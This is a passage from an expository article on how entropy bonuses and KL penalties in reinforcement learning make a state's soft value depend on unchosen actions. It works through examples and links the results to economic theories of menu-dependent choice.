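# How entropy and KL regularization make a state's value depend on unchosen actions in reinforcement learning

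## What are soft reinforcement learning and menu-independent preferences?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns, by acting and observing the results, to collect as much reward as it can. The agent may be a chess program, a controller for a robot arm or a language model that answers questions. In the textbook version, the objective includes only reward. Many algorithms used in practice add either an entropy bonus, which encourages varied behavior, or a KL penalty, which discourages departures from some fixed earlier behavior. Researchers call these additions regularization, and they call reinforcement learning that includes them "soft" or "regularized".

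Without the extra term, a situation is worth exactly as much as the best action available there, but adding the term can make its value depend on every available action, including those the agent rarely takes. Economists and philosophers have discussed a similar pattern in human choice for decades, asking whether a person's preferences may depend on the menu of options.

### Reward, value and the Bellman equation

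Reinforcement learning is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, and *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) gives the standard definition. At each time step, the agent is in some state s and picks an action a from A(s), the set of actions available in that state. The environment returns a numerical reward R(s, a) and moves the agent to a new state s′. The move may be random, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy π specifies the probability π(a|s) that the agent takes action a in state s.

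The set A(s) is the menu at s. Menus can differ between states, and a designer can add or remove actions. In chess, for example, a player in check usually has far fewer legal moves than one who is not.

The agent's aim is a high expected return, where the return is the sum of all rewards with later ones scaled down:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. It keeps an infinite sum of rewards finite and sets how far ahead the agent looks. By Roy's rule of thumb, the agent looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, or roughly 100 steps when γ is 0.99.

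Two quantities summarize the future. The value V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s onward. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a in s and then carries on with its policy. For any fixed policy, V(s) is the average of the Q-values at s, weighted by the probabilities with which the agent takes each action. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so an agent that wants only return loses nothing by putting all its probability on the action with the highest Q-value. That gives the Bellman optimality equations:

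V(s) = max Q(s, a), over all a in A(s)

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

The first equation turns a state's menu into a single number. The second includes that number in the Q-value of every action that might lead to that state. So if a modification to the first equation makes a state look slightly more valuable, the change can alter what the agent does many steps earlier, when it decides where to go.

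### Entropy bonuses and KL penalties

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For a policy at state s it is

H(π) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

with the sum over the menu and, by the usual convention, natural logarithms. A policy that always takes the same action has entropy 0. One that splits evenly between two actions has entropy log 2, about 0.69, and an even split over n actions gives log n, the most that n actions allow. A policy that takes one action 99% of the time and another 1% of the time has an entropy of about 0.06, which is small but not zero.

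Haarnoja and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, describe the objective that results from adding entropy to the reward, and they built one of the best-known algorithms of this family on it. With discounting, the agent maximizes

E[ Σ γᵗ ( R(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

The temperature α sets how much a unit of entropy counts relative to a unit of reward. As α goes to 0, the objective reduces to the ordinary one. A follow-up paper, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), states that the policy aims to maximize its entropy at each state it visits. The agent adds up future entropy bonuses just as it adds up future rewards, so the objective favors both varying its actions in the current state and reaching states where it can vary them with little loss of reward.

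The soft value of a state is the most that the agent can expect from that state onward when both terms count. Where the ordinary Bellman equation has a maximum, the soft one has a smoothed maximum, the log-sum-exp α log Σ exp(Q/α). (Notation varies a good deal. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, writes β for 1/α, so that a large β there means weak regularization.)

A KL penalty works with a comparison between two policies instead of the spread of one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of a policy π from a reference policy π_ref at state s is

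KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(a|s) log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) )

It is 0 when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. If the reference splits evenly between two actions and the agent goes 90–10, the divergence is about 0.37. If the agent always takes an action that the reference takes once in a thousand times, it is log 1000, about 6.9, and if the reference never takes that action it is infinite. The agent then maximizes

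E[ Σ γᵗ ( R(sₜ, aₜ) − β KL(π(·|sₜ)‖π_ref(·|sₜ)) ) ]

where β, the KL strength, sets the price of departing from the reference. The reference policy stays fixed during training. It is usually the agent as it was before reinforcement learning began.

The KL penalty is most familiar from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of fitting language models to people's preferences. Developers start with a model that already writes passable answers. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. In the common form that *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes, the predicted probability that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ depends only on the difference between the reward model's scores for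 the two answers. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that score well. The prompt is the state and each whole answer is an action, so the menu consists of every answer the model could write. Developers add the KL penalty because the reward model predicts human judgment imperfectly. As *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) explains, a policy trained only to raise the score may overfit to the reward model's flaws and begin to produce unnatural text. The reference policy is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that people now use the term RLHF loosely for several overlapping approaches, but reward minus a KL penalty is the standard objective.

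### Two senses of menu independence

The term "menu-independent preferences" can have two meanings, and an agent's preferences can satisfy one without the other.

In one sense, menu independence means that how two options compare does not depend on what else is on offer. The economist Amartya Sen's condition α makes this precise for deterministic choice. If an agent picks x from a large menu, it must also pick x from any smaller menu that contains x. For an agent that chooses with some randomness, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce gave a version in terms of odds in 1959, known as independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). If the agent is three times as likely to choose a as b, it must remain three times as likely when other options are added or removed.

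Sen did not think that a reasonable person must always satisfy such conditions. *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) retells one of the examples from Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). A distant acquaintance invites you over for tea, and you go rather than stay at home. Now suppose the acquaintance offers you a choice of tea or cocaine. You stay at home. You never wanted the cocaine, but adding it to the menu reversed your choice between the other two options. This violates condition α, because you choose staying at home from the three options but not from the original two.

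This behavior makes sense because you learned something about the house from the offer of cocaine. Sen calls this the "epistemic value" of a menu. Bossert and Suzumura show that a fixed ranking of outcomes can produce the reversal: tea in a house you presume to be free of cocaine is best, then staying at home, then tea in a house where people take cocaine, and last the cocaine itself. The offer changes which of the two tea outcomes you expect if you choose tea.

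A menu can also affect a choice without giving the chooser any information. In another of Sen's examples, a polite guest leaves the last apple in the basket but takes one when there are two. The guest learns nothing from the second apple, but its presence makes it polite to take one. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, gives a general reason why such cases can arise: preferences may be sensitive to the process of choosing. Sen had drawn a strong conclusion in 1993, that nobody can tell whether a pattern of choices is consistent without looking at something outside the choices, such as the chooser's aims or norms. One can reject the strong version and still accept that whether preferences count as menu-dependent depends on how finely we describe the options.

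The other sense of menu independence concerns the value of whole menus. Suppose you choose a menu now and an item from it later, as when you choose a restaurant. Under best-element valuation, a menu is worth exactly as much as its best item. Merging two menus then never improves on the better one, because the best item in the merged menu was already in one of them. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, relaxed this rule by studying preferences under which a menu is still at least as good as every smaller menu inside it, but the union of two menus may be strictly better than either.

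A common kind of learning agent is menu-independent in one sense but not the other. Q-learning, which Roy also describes, estimates the value of the next state as the maximum of its Q-values. This is best-element valuation, so adding a worse action doesn't change the estimate. To keep exploring while it learns, such an agent often follows the ε-greedy rule: with a small probability ε it picks an action at random from the whole menu, and otherwise it takes the one that currently looks best. Pitis points out that this rule violates IIA. With ε at 0.1 and two actions, the agent takes the better one 95% of the time, at odds of 19 to 1. Adding a third action, worse than both, changes the odds between the original two to 28 to 1.

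The opposite combination is also possible. A diner might rank dishes the same way in every restaurant and always order the favorite, yet pay a little more to choose from a longer menu even when the favorite is the same. The diner's choices of dish satisfy condition α, but best-element valuation fails.

### How a reward maximizer treats a new action

An agent that only maximizes reward, with no added exploration rule, satisfies both conditions. Suppose a designer adds an action c to the menu at state s and changes nothing else. If c's Q-value, computed from the old state values, is no higher than V(s), the old values still solve the Bellman equations of the enlarged problem, because the maximum at s is the same and the other equations have not changed. With γ below 1, those equations have only one solution, so every state keeps its old value. If c's Q-value is higher than V(s), the value of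 s rises, and so may the values of states from which the agent can reach s.

Condition α follows because if the agent picks an old action from the enlarged menu, then c was no better than that action. Adding c therefore changed no values, and the agent could have picked the same action without it.

Adding an action can reverse the ranking of two existing actions when one of them leads back to the same state. Suppose a pays 10 and ends the episode, b pays 0.5 and returns the agent to the same menu, and γ is 0.9. With only these two actions, a is worth 10 and b is worth 9.5. If we add an action that pays 20 and ends the episode, b now leads back to a state worth 20, so b is worth 18.5 and ranks above a. The ranking changes because b's outcome includes another choice from the menu, which is now better, so this isn't true menu dependence. As in the tea party example, the label stayed the same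 but the outcome changed. The reversal can happen only when the new action is better than the old best, and the agent then takes the new action.

As a benchmark, suppose an agent values each state by its best action and stands in a corridor between two rooms. The left room offers actions worth 10 and 8, and the right room offers one worth 10. Entering either room takes one step and earns no reward, so with γ = 0.9 each room is worth 9 from the corridor and the agent is indifferent. If the left room gains an action worth 12, its value from the corridor rises to 10.8 and the agent goes left. If the added action is worth 3 instead, both rooms are still worth 9. Adding a thousand actions worth 3, or removing the one worth 8, would also leave the agent indifferent. Pitis expresses this with derivatives. Under the hard maximum, a small change in the best action's Q-value changes the state's value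 by the same amount, while a small change in any other action's Q-value does not affect it.

For a pure reward maximizer, adding an action changes a state's value only if the new action is better than every action already available. An entropy bonus or a KL penalty replaces the maximum with a smoother function, and it is no longer obvious how adding an action the agent would not want should affect the state's value.

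## Why does adding an action raise the soft value, and by how much?

With an entropy bonus, adding any action with a finite Q-value raises the state's value, however bad the action is. The increase depends on the temperature and on how often the agent takes the new action.

### The policy that maximizes reward plus entropy

Take a single state with n actions and treat their Q-values as fixed for now. The agent picks a probability π(a) for each action so as to maximize

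Σ π(a) Q(a) + α H(π)

The best compromise between the two terms is the softmax policy, which many papers call the Boltzmann policy:

π*(a) = exp(Q(a)/α) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(Q(a)/α)

Gao and Pavel (2017), in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function*, get this from the standard conditions for a constrained maximum. A shorter proof comes from Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*. They write it for a KL penalty, but the same algebra works for entropy. Taking logarithms in the definition of π* gives

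Q(a) = α log π*(a) + α log Z

Now substitute this for Q(a) in the objective, for any policy π at all. The term α log Z comes out of the sum, because probabilities add up to one, and what remains is a KL divergence:

Σ π(a) Q(a) + α H(π) = α log Z − α KL(π‖π*)

Only the last term depends on π, and it vanishes only when π is π*. So the softmax policy is the unique maximizer, and the maximum is

V = α log Z = α log Σ exp(Q(a)/α)

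This is the log-sum-exp. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the step the Gibbs variational principle, after its origin in statistical physics. (The vocabulary is a bit of a trap. "Softmax" here always means the policy, but Gao and Pavel warn that some authors use the word for the log-sum-exp.)

In a problem with many steps, each Q-value includes the discounted soft value of the next state, so the Q-values aren't fixed. The equations still have exactly one solution when γ is below 1. Pitis explains that if no Q-value changes by more than some amount, the log-sum-exp can't change by more than that amount either, so each round of updating multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

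A rearrangement by Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, helps to show what is going on. Under the optimal policy, every action a satisfies

V = Q(a) − α log π*(a)

An action with a lower Q-value is chosen less often, which makes its −log π term larger by exactly enough to make up the difference. As an action's probability goes to zero, −log π grows without limit, so giving a little probability to an unused action with a finite Q-value always raises the soft value.

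### The gain from one more action

Suppose a designer adds an action c with Q-value q and the other Q-values stay as they were. The sum Z grows by exp(q/α). Let p be the probability with which the agent takes c on the enlarged menu. By the softmax formula, p is c's share of the new sum, so the old terms make up the remaining 1 − p, and the new sum is the old one divided by 1 − p. Taking logarithms and multiplying by α gives

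V(new) − V(old) = −α log(1 − p)

The Q-value q affects the gain only through p. When p is small, the gain is about αp. The identity also holds when several actions are added at once, with p as their combined probability. Pitis uses a version of this identity as an axiom about rational choice.

The same result follows from Schulman and colleagues' formula. The best policy that never takes c is the old softmax policy, and its KL divergence from the new optimum is −log(1 − p). Adding c therefore raises the soft value by exactly the amount the agent would lose by ignoring it.

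Pitis calls the derivative version marginal consistency. If an action's Q-value rises by a small amount, the soft value rises by π(a) times that amount, even if the action isn't the best one. Adding an action is equivalent to raising its Q-value from minus infinity to q, and the resulting increases in the soft value add up to −α log(1 − p).

For a state with one existing action, at α = 1, the gain falls off quickly as the added action gets worse:

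| How much worse the added action is | Probability of taking it | Gain in soft value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a clone) | 50% | 0.693 |
| 0.9 | 28.9% | 0.341 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 0.127 |
| 5 | 0.67% | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 0.000045 |

### Upper and lower bounds

Gao and Pavel bound the log-sum-exp in one line. The sum Z is at least as large as its largest term and at most n times that term. Taking logarithms gives

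max Q ≤ V ≤ max Q + α log n

*Soft Q(λ)* (2026) states the same bounds at a temperature of 1. The soft value equals max Q only if exactly one action has a finite value. It reaches the upper bound when all n actions are equally good, because the agent can then choose evenly among them without losing any reward. *Decoupling Regularization from the Action Space* (Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon, 2024) gives the example of a state with n actions that all yield zero reward, where the soft value is α log n. With α = 1 and 1,000 actions, the soft value is about 6.9.

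Adding an exact copy of an action that the agent takes with probability p raises the state's soft value by α log(1 + p). If the state has only one action, then p = 1 and the copy adds α log 2, about 0.69α, even though it lets the agent achieve nothing new. Copying an action that the agent rarely takes makes little difference, because p is small.

All of this assumes that the Q-values of the old actions stay fixed. If an old action leads back to the same state, its Q-value rises too, which raises the state's value further. Suppose a state's only action gives zero reward and returns the agent to that state, with γ = 0.9 and α = 1. The state's soft value is 0. Cloning the action adds log 2 on every visit and raises the soft value to 6.93, ten times the one-step gain.

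Without discounting, the increase can be much larger. Mohammadpour and colleagues analyze a state with one exit and n loops, where every action gives the same reward r. With r = −2 and α = 1, the state's soft value is −2 with no loops and 0.94 with seven. With eight loops it is infinite, because an agent that picks evenly among them gains log 8, or about 2.08, in entropy each time it loops, which is more than the 2 it loses in reward.

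### One room, worked through

In a room with a single action worth 0.9, after which the episode ends, the agent has no choice to make, so its entropy is zero and, with α = 1, the soft value is 0.90. If the room also has an action worth 0, the exponentials of the two values are 2.46 and 1, so the agent takes the old action 71% of the time and the new one 29%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.90 | 0.64 |
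| Entropy bonus | 0 | 0.60 |
| Soft value | 0.90 | 1.24 |

The agent loses 0.26 of expected reward and gains 0.60 of entropy, so the soft value rises by 0.34, which is −log(1 − 0.29). An agent that maximized only reward would still value the room at 0.90.

If we instead add 1,000 actions worth −5 each to the original room, each new action contributes exp(−5), about 0.0067, to the sum. Together they contribute 6.74, while the action worth 0.9 contributes 2.46. The agent takes each new action less than 0.1% of the time, but it takes one of the 1,000 about 73% of the time. Expected reward drops to −3.42, but entropy adds 5.64, so the soft value rises to 2.22.

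Lee, Choi and Oh (2017), in *Sparse Markov Decision Processes with Causal Sparse Tsallis Entropy Regularization*, treat this as a practical weakness of softmax policies. Such a policy tends to give non-negligible probability to actions that aren't worth considering, increasingly so as the number of actions grows. They show that the loss in expected return can grow with the logarithm of that number.

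Adding the first of the thousand actions alone would raise the value by 0.0027. Adding the last raises it by only 0.00073, because 999 similar actions are already available. Removing any one of the thousand likewise lowers the value by only 0.00073, because the agent can shift to the other 999. A thousand such losses would total 0.73, but removing all the actions together lowers the value by 1.32.

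Capps, Dranove and Satterthwaite (2003), in *Competition and market power in option demand markets*, used this arithmetic to measure how much a hospital adds to a health insurer's network. In their model, patients' choices follow the softmax formula, and a hospital adds log(1/(1 − s)) to a patient's expected utility, where s is the probability that the patient chooses it. This is the gain identity at α = 1. In data from San Diego, the sum of this measure over patients was a highly significant predictor of hospital profits. They also used the measure to study mergers, since hospitals that bargain as a group can threaten to leave the network together. They estimated that a merger of three neighboring suburban hospitals would raise prices by more than 10% if costs did not change.

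The effect of the thousand bad actions depends heavily on the temperature. At α = 0.1, each action worth −5 has a weight of exp(−59) relative to the good action, worth 0.9. It would take about 4 × 10²⁵ of them to raise the soft value as much as one clone of the good action. Whether a long list of bad actions matters depends on how its length compares with exp(gap/α), where the gap is the difference in Q-value between the good action and a bad one.

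### What "never chosen" can mean

Under the exact soft optimum, adding an action raises a state's value by −α log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the agent chooses that action. The gain is zero only when p is zero. A rarely chosen action raises the value a little, by about αp. "Never chosen" can mean three different things, and whether the action raises the value depends on which is meant.

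If "unchosen" means that the agent takes the action with probability zero, adding the action does not change the soft value. The best policy on the larger action set never takes the new action, so that policy was already available on the smaller set, with the same reward and the same entropy. With an entropy bonus, the best policy gives an action zero probability only if the action's Q-value is minus infinity, which is equivalent to leaving the action out of the set.

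With other bonuses, the optimal policy can give probability zero to actions with finite Q-values. Lee and colleagues replace the policy's entropy with (1/2) Σ π(a)(1 − π(a)), a version of Tsallis entropy. In the original room at α = 1, an added action then gets some probability only if it is worth more than −0.1. The thousand actions worth −5 get none, and the room's value stays at exactly 0.90. An action worth 0 gets 5% and raises the value to 0.9025. However many actions there are, this bonus can't raise a state's value more than α/2 above the value of its best action.

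More loosely, an "unchosen" action is one that nobody has seen the agent take. If a single action worth −5 joins the one worth 0.9, the agent takes it 0.27% of the time, and there is a 76% chance that it will not appear in a record of 100 visits. Adding it raises the soft value by only 0.0027. A large gain can't go unnoticed in this way, because a gain of half the temperature requires the agent to take the added action, or one of the added batch, at least 39% of the time. Individual members of a large batch can still be missing from the record. About 73 of the 100 visits go to the thousand added actions as a group, but any particular one has a 93% chance of being absent.

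In the soft Q-learning that Schulman and colleagues describe, an agent learns its Q-values by updating its estimates with the log-sum-exp over all actions at the next state, including any it has not tried there. An untried action's contribution is therefore based on a guess, which may be too high or too low.

Finally, "never chosen" can describe greedy execution, in which a developer trains an agent with the entropy bonus and then runs it by always taking the action with the highest Q-value. In the room with actions worth 0.9 and 0, this agent takes the first every time. Yet the value it learned for the room is 1.24, of which 0.34 is there because of the action it now never takes. Here the claim about never-chosen actions is true, but only because the value belongs to a different policy from the one the agent is running. The value of 1.24 assumes that the agent mixes its actions and collects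 entropy for doing so, while the greedy agent collects 0.90 and no entropy. (Papers on soft reinforcement learning can confuse matters here: *Soft Q(λ)*, for example, applies the word "greedy" to the Boltzmann policy itself.)

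## Does a KL penalty have the same effect as an entropy bonus?

Adding an action always raises a state's value under an entropy bonus. Under a KL penalty, it can raise or lower the value, depending on how much probability the reference policy gives the new action and whether that probability comes from the existing actions.

### The soft value with a reference policy

The derivation of the log-sum-exp carries over almost unchanged. For a single state with fixed Q-values, Schulman and colleagues show that the best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(Q/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. The soft value is the logarithm of the sum before rescaling, times β:

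V = β log Σ π_ref(a) exp(Q(a)/β)

The reference policy can be almost any policy. *Will it Blend?* (2018) mentions expert demonstrations as one source for it. Van der Laan and Kallus (2025) point out in *Soft Fitted Q-Iteration without Bellman Completeness* that when an agent learns from a fixed dataset, the policy that generated the data is a natural choice, because it keeps the agent near actions that the data cover.

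With a KL penalty, the reference probabilities sum to one, so the sum inside the logarithm is a weighted average and V can't exceed the highest Q-value, whereas with an entropy bonus V can't be lower than the highest Q-value. *Extreme Q-Learning* (Garg, Hejna and colleagues, 2023) proves that V under a KL penalty falls as β grows, from the highest Q-value when β is close to zero to the reference policy's average Q-value when β is very large. The two formulas are easy to mix up. *Soft Q(λ)*, for example, explains the version with a reference policy by quoting the bounds for the version without one.

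If the reference is uniform over n actions, then KL(π‖π_ref) = log n − H(π). A KL penalty of strength β is therefore an entropy bonus at temperature β, minus β log n. Schulman and colleagues say that a uniform reference gives the entropy bonus "up to a constant", and van der Laan and Kallus say much the same. The β log n term is constant for a fixed set of actions, but it changes when an action is added.

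### Fixed weights and renormalized references

To see both cases at once, replace the reference probabilities with arbitrary positive weights:

V = β log Σ w(a) exp(Q(a)/β)

An entropy bonus gives every action a weight of 1. If adding an action doesn't change the existing actions' weights, the sum gains a positive term and V rises, however bad the new action is. V again rises by −β log(1 − p), where p is the new action's probability.

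A KL penalty can have the same effect as an entropy bonus. Suppose the reference policy splits evenly between an action worth 0.9 and one worth 0, the penalty coefficient β is 1, and a designer blocks the second action without changing the reference. The agent then has to take the first action every time, which incurs a KL penalty of log 2, so the state is worth only 0.21. Unblocking the second action raises the state's value to 0.55.

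Suppose instead that the reference's probabilities always sum to one over the available actions. While the room has only the action worth 0.9, the reference takes that action every time, so the agent incurs no penalty and the room's value is 0.90. Adding the action worth 0, with a reference probability of one half, lowers the value to 0.55. The agent acts as it would under an entropy bonus and has the same expected reward, 0.64, but it now incurs a penalty of 0.09 for departing from an even split.

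In general, let ε be the probability that the renormalized reference gives the new action. If the old actions keep their proportions, each old reference probability shrinks by a factor of 1 − ε. With q for the new action's Q-value, that gives

V(new) = β log( (1 − ε) exp(V/β) + ε exp(q/β) )

This is again a kind of average, so the new value lies between V and q and rises only if q is greater than V. The change also has a form that doesn't mention q:

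V(new) − V = β log( (1 − ε) / (1 − p) )

So the value rises exactly when the agent takes the new action more often than the reference does. If the action is so bad that the agent in effect never takes it, p is zero and the value drops by −β log(1 − ε), because the agent is penalized for avoiding an action the reference sometimes takes. *Will it Blend?* gives an example with two actions and a uniform reference, where always taking the better action incurs a penalty of β log 2. Occasionally taking the worse action gives a higher total, however small β is.

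For a state with one existing action, at α = β = 1, the changes in value are as follows:

| Added action, compared with the old one | Entropy bonus | KL, reference gives it 50% | KL, reference gives it 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 better | +2.127 | +1.434 | +0.062 |
| Equally good | +0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 worse | +0.341 | −0.352 | −0.006 |
| 5 worse | +0.007 | −0.686 | −0.010 |

Adding a very bad action barely changes a state's value under an entropy bonus. But under a KL penalty with a reference policy renormalized to include the new action, very bad actions lower the value the most, up to a limit set by ε, the new action's probability under the reference. If ε is zero, the new action doesn't change the value, because taking it would incur an infinite penalty.

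With a KL penalty, the number of bad actions affects the state's value only through the probability the reference policy gives them. Under an entropy bonus, the thousand actions worth −5 raised the room's value from 0.90 to 2.22. With a KL penalty and a uniform reference over all 1,001 actions, the agent behaves exactly the same way, but the value falls to −4.69. If the reference gives the thousand bad actions a total probability of only 1%, the value falls to 0.89, and a single action worth −5 with that same 1% would lower it by the same amount.

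Under a KL penalty, a new action can raise a state's value even if it is worse than the best existing action. With a uniform reference, the room with actions worth 0.9 and 0 has a value of 0.55. Adding a third action worth 0.7 raises this to 0.60, while adding one worth 0.5 instead lowers it to 0.53. So a KL penalty, like an entropy bonus, makes a state's value depend on more than its best action. Whether that makes the agent's preferences menu-dependent is a separate question.

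### Clones and mellowmax

Adding a clone of an action has no effect if the clone's reference probability comes entirely from the action it copies. Suppose the reference policy takes an action with probability 0.5, and a designer replaces that action with five identical copies, each with reference probability 0.1. The copies' five terms in the sum add up to the original action's term, so the state's value stays the same, and the agent is as likely to choose one of the copies as it was to choose the original.

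A reference that is uniform over labels behaves differently, because adding a clone lowers the probability it gives every existing action. In the room with actions worth 0.9 and 0, cloning the good action raises the value from 0.55 to 0.68, and cloning the bad one lowers it to 0.40. Neither clone lets the agent do anything new. The value changes because the reference becomes better or worse on average.

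The soft value under a uniform reference has a name of its own in reinforcement learning. Asadi and Littman (2017), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, call it mellowmax and write it as

mm(Q) = (1/ω) log( (1/n) Σ exp(ωQ(a)) )

where ω is 1/β. It approaches the maximum as ω grows and the plain average as ω goes to zero. They wanted a replacement for another common way of smoothing the maximum, which averages the Q-values using softmax probabilities as weights. In a problem with two states and two actions, they found that this average could give two different solutions to the Bellman equations, and that a standard learning algorithm wandered between them. Mellowmax always gives a single solution.

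The log-sum-exp also does this, without dividing by n. Dividing the sum by n turns the log-sum-exp into a kind of average, which returns 3 for any list of 3s, however long.

Asadi and Littman also pair mellowmax with a softmax policy whose temperature they adjust at each state until the expected Q-value equals the mellowmax value. For the room with actions worth 0.9 and 0 and ω = 1, this policy takes the better action 61% of the time instead of 71%. The room's value is again 0.55, but here it is the expected reward with no penalty subtracted.

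### A scale from entropy bonus to KL penalty

Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*, place the entropy bonus and the uniform KL penalty on a single scale. They model a person who makes choices over several periods, where each option consists of an outcome now and a menu for the next period. The value U(a) of an option is the utility of its outcome plus a discount factor δ times the value of the menu it leads to. A menu of n options is worth

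log Σ exp(U(a)) − κ log n

The formula fixes the temperature at 1. (At temperature α, it becomes α log Σ exp(U(a)/α) − κα log n.) The parameter κ measures a property called choice aversion. With κ = 0, the formula is the soft value under an entropy bonus, which is also the standard model of repeated choice in applied economics. With κ = 1, it is mellowmax, the soft value under a KL penalty with a uniform reference.

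In a one-off choice, κ doesn't affect the choice probabilities, because it subtracts the same amount whichever option the person picks. The probabilities follow the softmax formula for every κ, so κ can be inferred only from choices between menus.

Fudenberg and Strzalecki prove that three descriptions of such a person are equivalent:

- Random payoffs. Just before choosing, the person sees a random shock to the payoff of each option and takes the best total. The shocks are independent, average zero and follow an extreme-value distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the high side. The expected value of the best total is then exactly the log-sum-exp. A longer menu gives more chances of a lucky draw, and κ log n offsets some or all of that advantage.
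- Deliberate randomizing. The person picks choice probabilities to maximize expected utility plus entropy, minus κ log n. The last two terms can be regrouped as (1 − κ) times the entropy, minus κ times the KL divergence from a uniform choice. At κ = 1 only the divergence remains, and one can read it as a cost of attention: choosing at random takes no effort, but picking out the better option does.
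- Weights. Each option has a weight, exp(U), and the person chooses it in proportion to that weight. The value of a menu depends on its total weight and its size.

The proof works backward from the last period, where all three descriptions imply softmax choice. They also assign the same value to each last-period menu, so they imply the same choice probabilities in the period before, and so on back to the start. Therefore, we can't tell from any record of a person's choices which description is true of them.

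The penalty has to be a multiple of log n because of an axiom called replica invariance. Under this axiom, replacing every option in two menus with the same number of equally good copies doesn't change the person's odds of choosing one menu over the other. Going from 1 option to 2 must then change the penalty by the same amount as going from 10 to 20, and only a logarithm has this property.

Two other axioms show how the ends of the scale differ. Suppose we merge two menus and record which options the person picks. At κ = 0, the person prefers the menu whose options have the higher total probability of being picked, and at κ = 1, the menu with the higher average probability per option. In the earlier example, the thousand options worth −5 each get 73% of the choices between them, and the one worth 0.9 gets the rest. At κ = 0 the person would therefore prefer the thousand bad options, which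 are worth 1.91 as a menu, to the single good one. At κ = 1 the thousand are worth −5 as a menu, so the person would prefer the good option.

### When a new option is welcome

Adding an option that the person then chooses with probability p raises the log-sum-exp by −log(1 − p), as before. If the menu had n options, the penalty rises by κ log((n + 1)/n). Comparing the two gives Fudenberg and Strzalecki's Proposition 3, which says that the person wants the new option if and only if

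p > 1 − (n/(n + 1))^κ

| κ | Joining a menu of one | Joining a menu of nine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | always welcome | always welcome |
| 0.5 | p above 29.3% | p above 5.1% |
| 1 | p above 50% | p above 10% |
| 2 | p above 75% | p above 19% |

At κ = 1, the new option must get more than an even share of the choices. This is the earlier condition for a KL penalty, p > ε, with ε = 1/(n + 1). The scale covers only penalties that depend on menu size, so it leaves out references that favor some actions over others.

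When an action worth 0 joins one worth 0.9, the policy picks the new action with probability p = 28.9%. Adding that action raises the state's value for any κ below 0.49 and slightly lowers the value at κ = 0.5.

The parameter κ also controls how a merged menu compares with its two parts, provided they share no options. At κ = 1, the merged menu is never better than the better part or worse than the worse one. It can be better than both parts when κ is below 1 and worse than both when κ is above 1. For example, at κ = 2, two equally good options together are worth 0.69 less than either alone.

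Their example of a student choosing between work and college shows how κ affects an earlier decision. College leads to a choice between two jobs, while work leads to one job. Suppose all three jobs are equally good and studying is as pleasant as working. The only difference is that college offers a choice later, which is worth (1 − κ) log 2. With δ = 0.9, the student goes to college 65% of the time if κ = 0, 50% if κ = 1 and 35% if κ = 2.

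In another example, a magazine reader can either subscribe or decide about each issue separately, with price differences set aside. A reader who would skip one issue in four is more likely than not to subscribe once κ exceeds 0.42. Subscribing brings some unwanted issues but avoids the repeated decisions.

### Deciding early or late

The same parameter, κ, determines whether the person prefers to decide early or late. Suppose an outcome will arrive in period 5, and the person can choose it in either period 1 or period 5. Fudenberg and Strzalecki prove that the person always prefers to choose early if κ = 0, and never prefers to if κ is 1 or more. Raising κ can change the person's preference from early to late, but not from late to early.

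With κ = 0, choosing itself adds value, and because of discounting it adds more when it happens sooner. If δ = 0.9 and there are two equally good outcomes, choosing between them in period 1 adds 0.62 to the value in period 0, while choosing in period 5 adds only 0.41, even though the outcome is equally good either way.

At κ = 1, a choice between equally good outcomes adds no value, so the person doesn't care when they make it. If the outcomes are worth 2 and 0, however, the early choice is worth 0.77 and the late one 0.85. Someone who chooses early incurs the full penalty for departing from a uniform choice in period 1, while the benefit arrives four periods later and is discounted. Choosing late discounts the penalty as well.

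This link between liking long menus and deciding early depends on the random payoff shocks applying to every action, including one that only commits the person to a later outcome. If shocks applied only to the outcomes themselves, people would always weakly prefer both longer menus and later decisions. Soft reinforcement learning matches the first assumption, since an agent receives an entropy bonus whenever it acts, whether or not the action has an immediate result. Fudenberg and Strzalecki knew of no data on how common each combination of preferences is among people. They report that they would sometimes rather have one great option than the same option alongside several awful ones.

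### Choice aversion on the road

Transport researchers use the κ = 0 model, which they call recursive logit, to predict drivers' routes. In this model, a driver chooses a road at each junction, taking later choices into account. *Constrained Recursive Logit for Route Choice Analysis* (2025) describes the method as a special case of economists' models of repeated choice.

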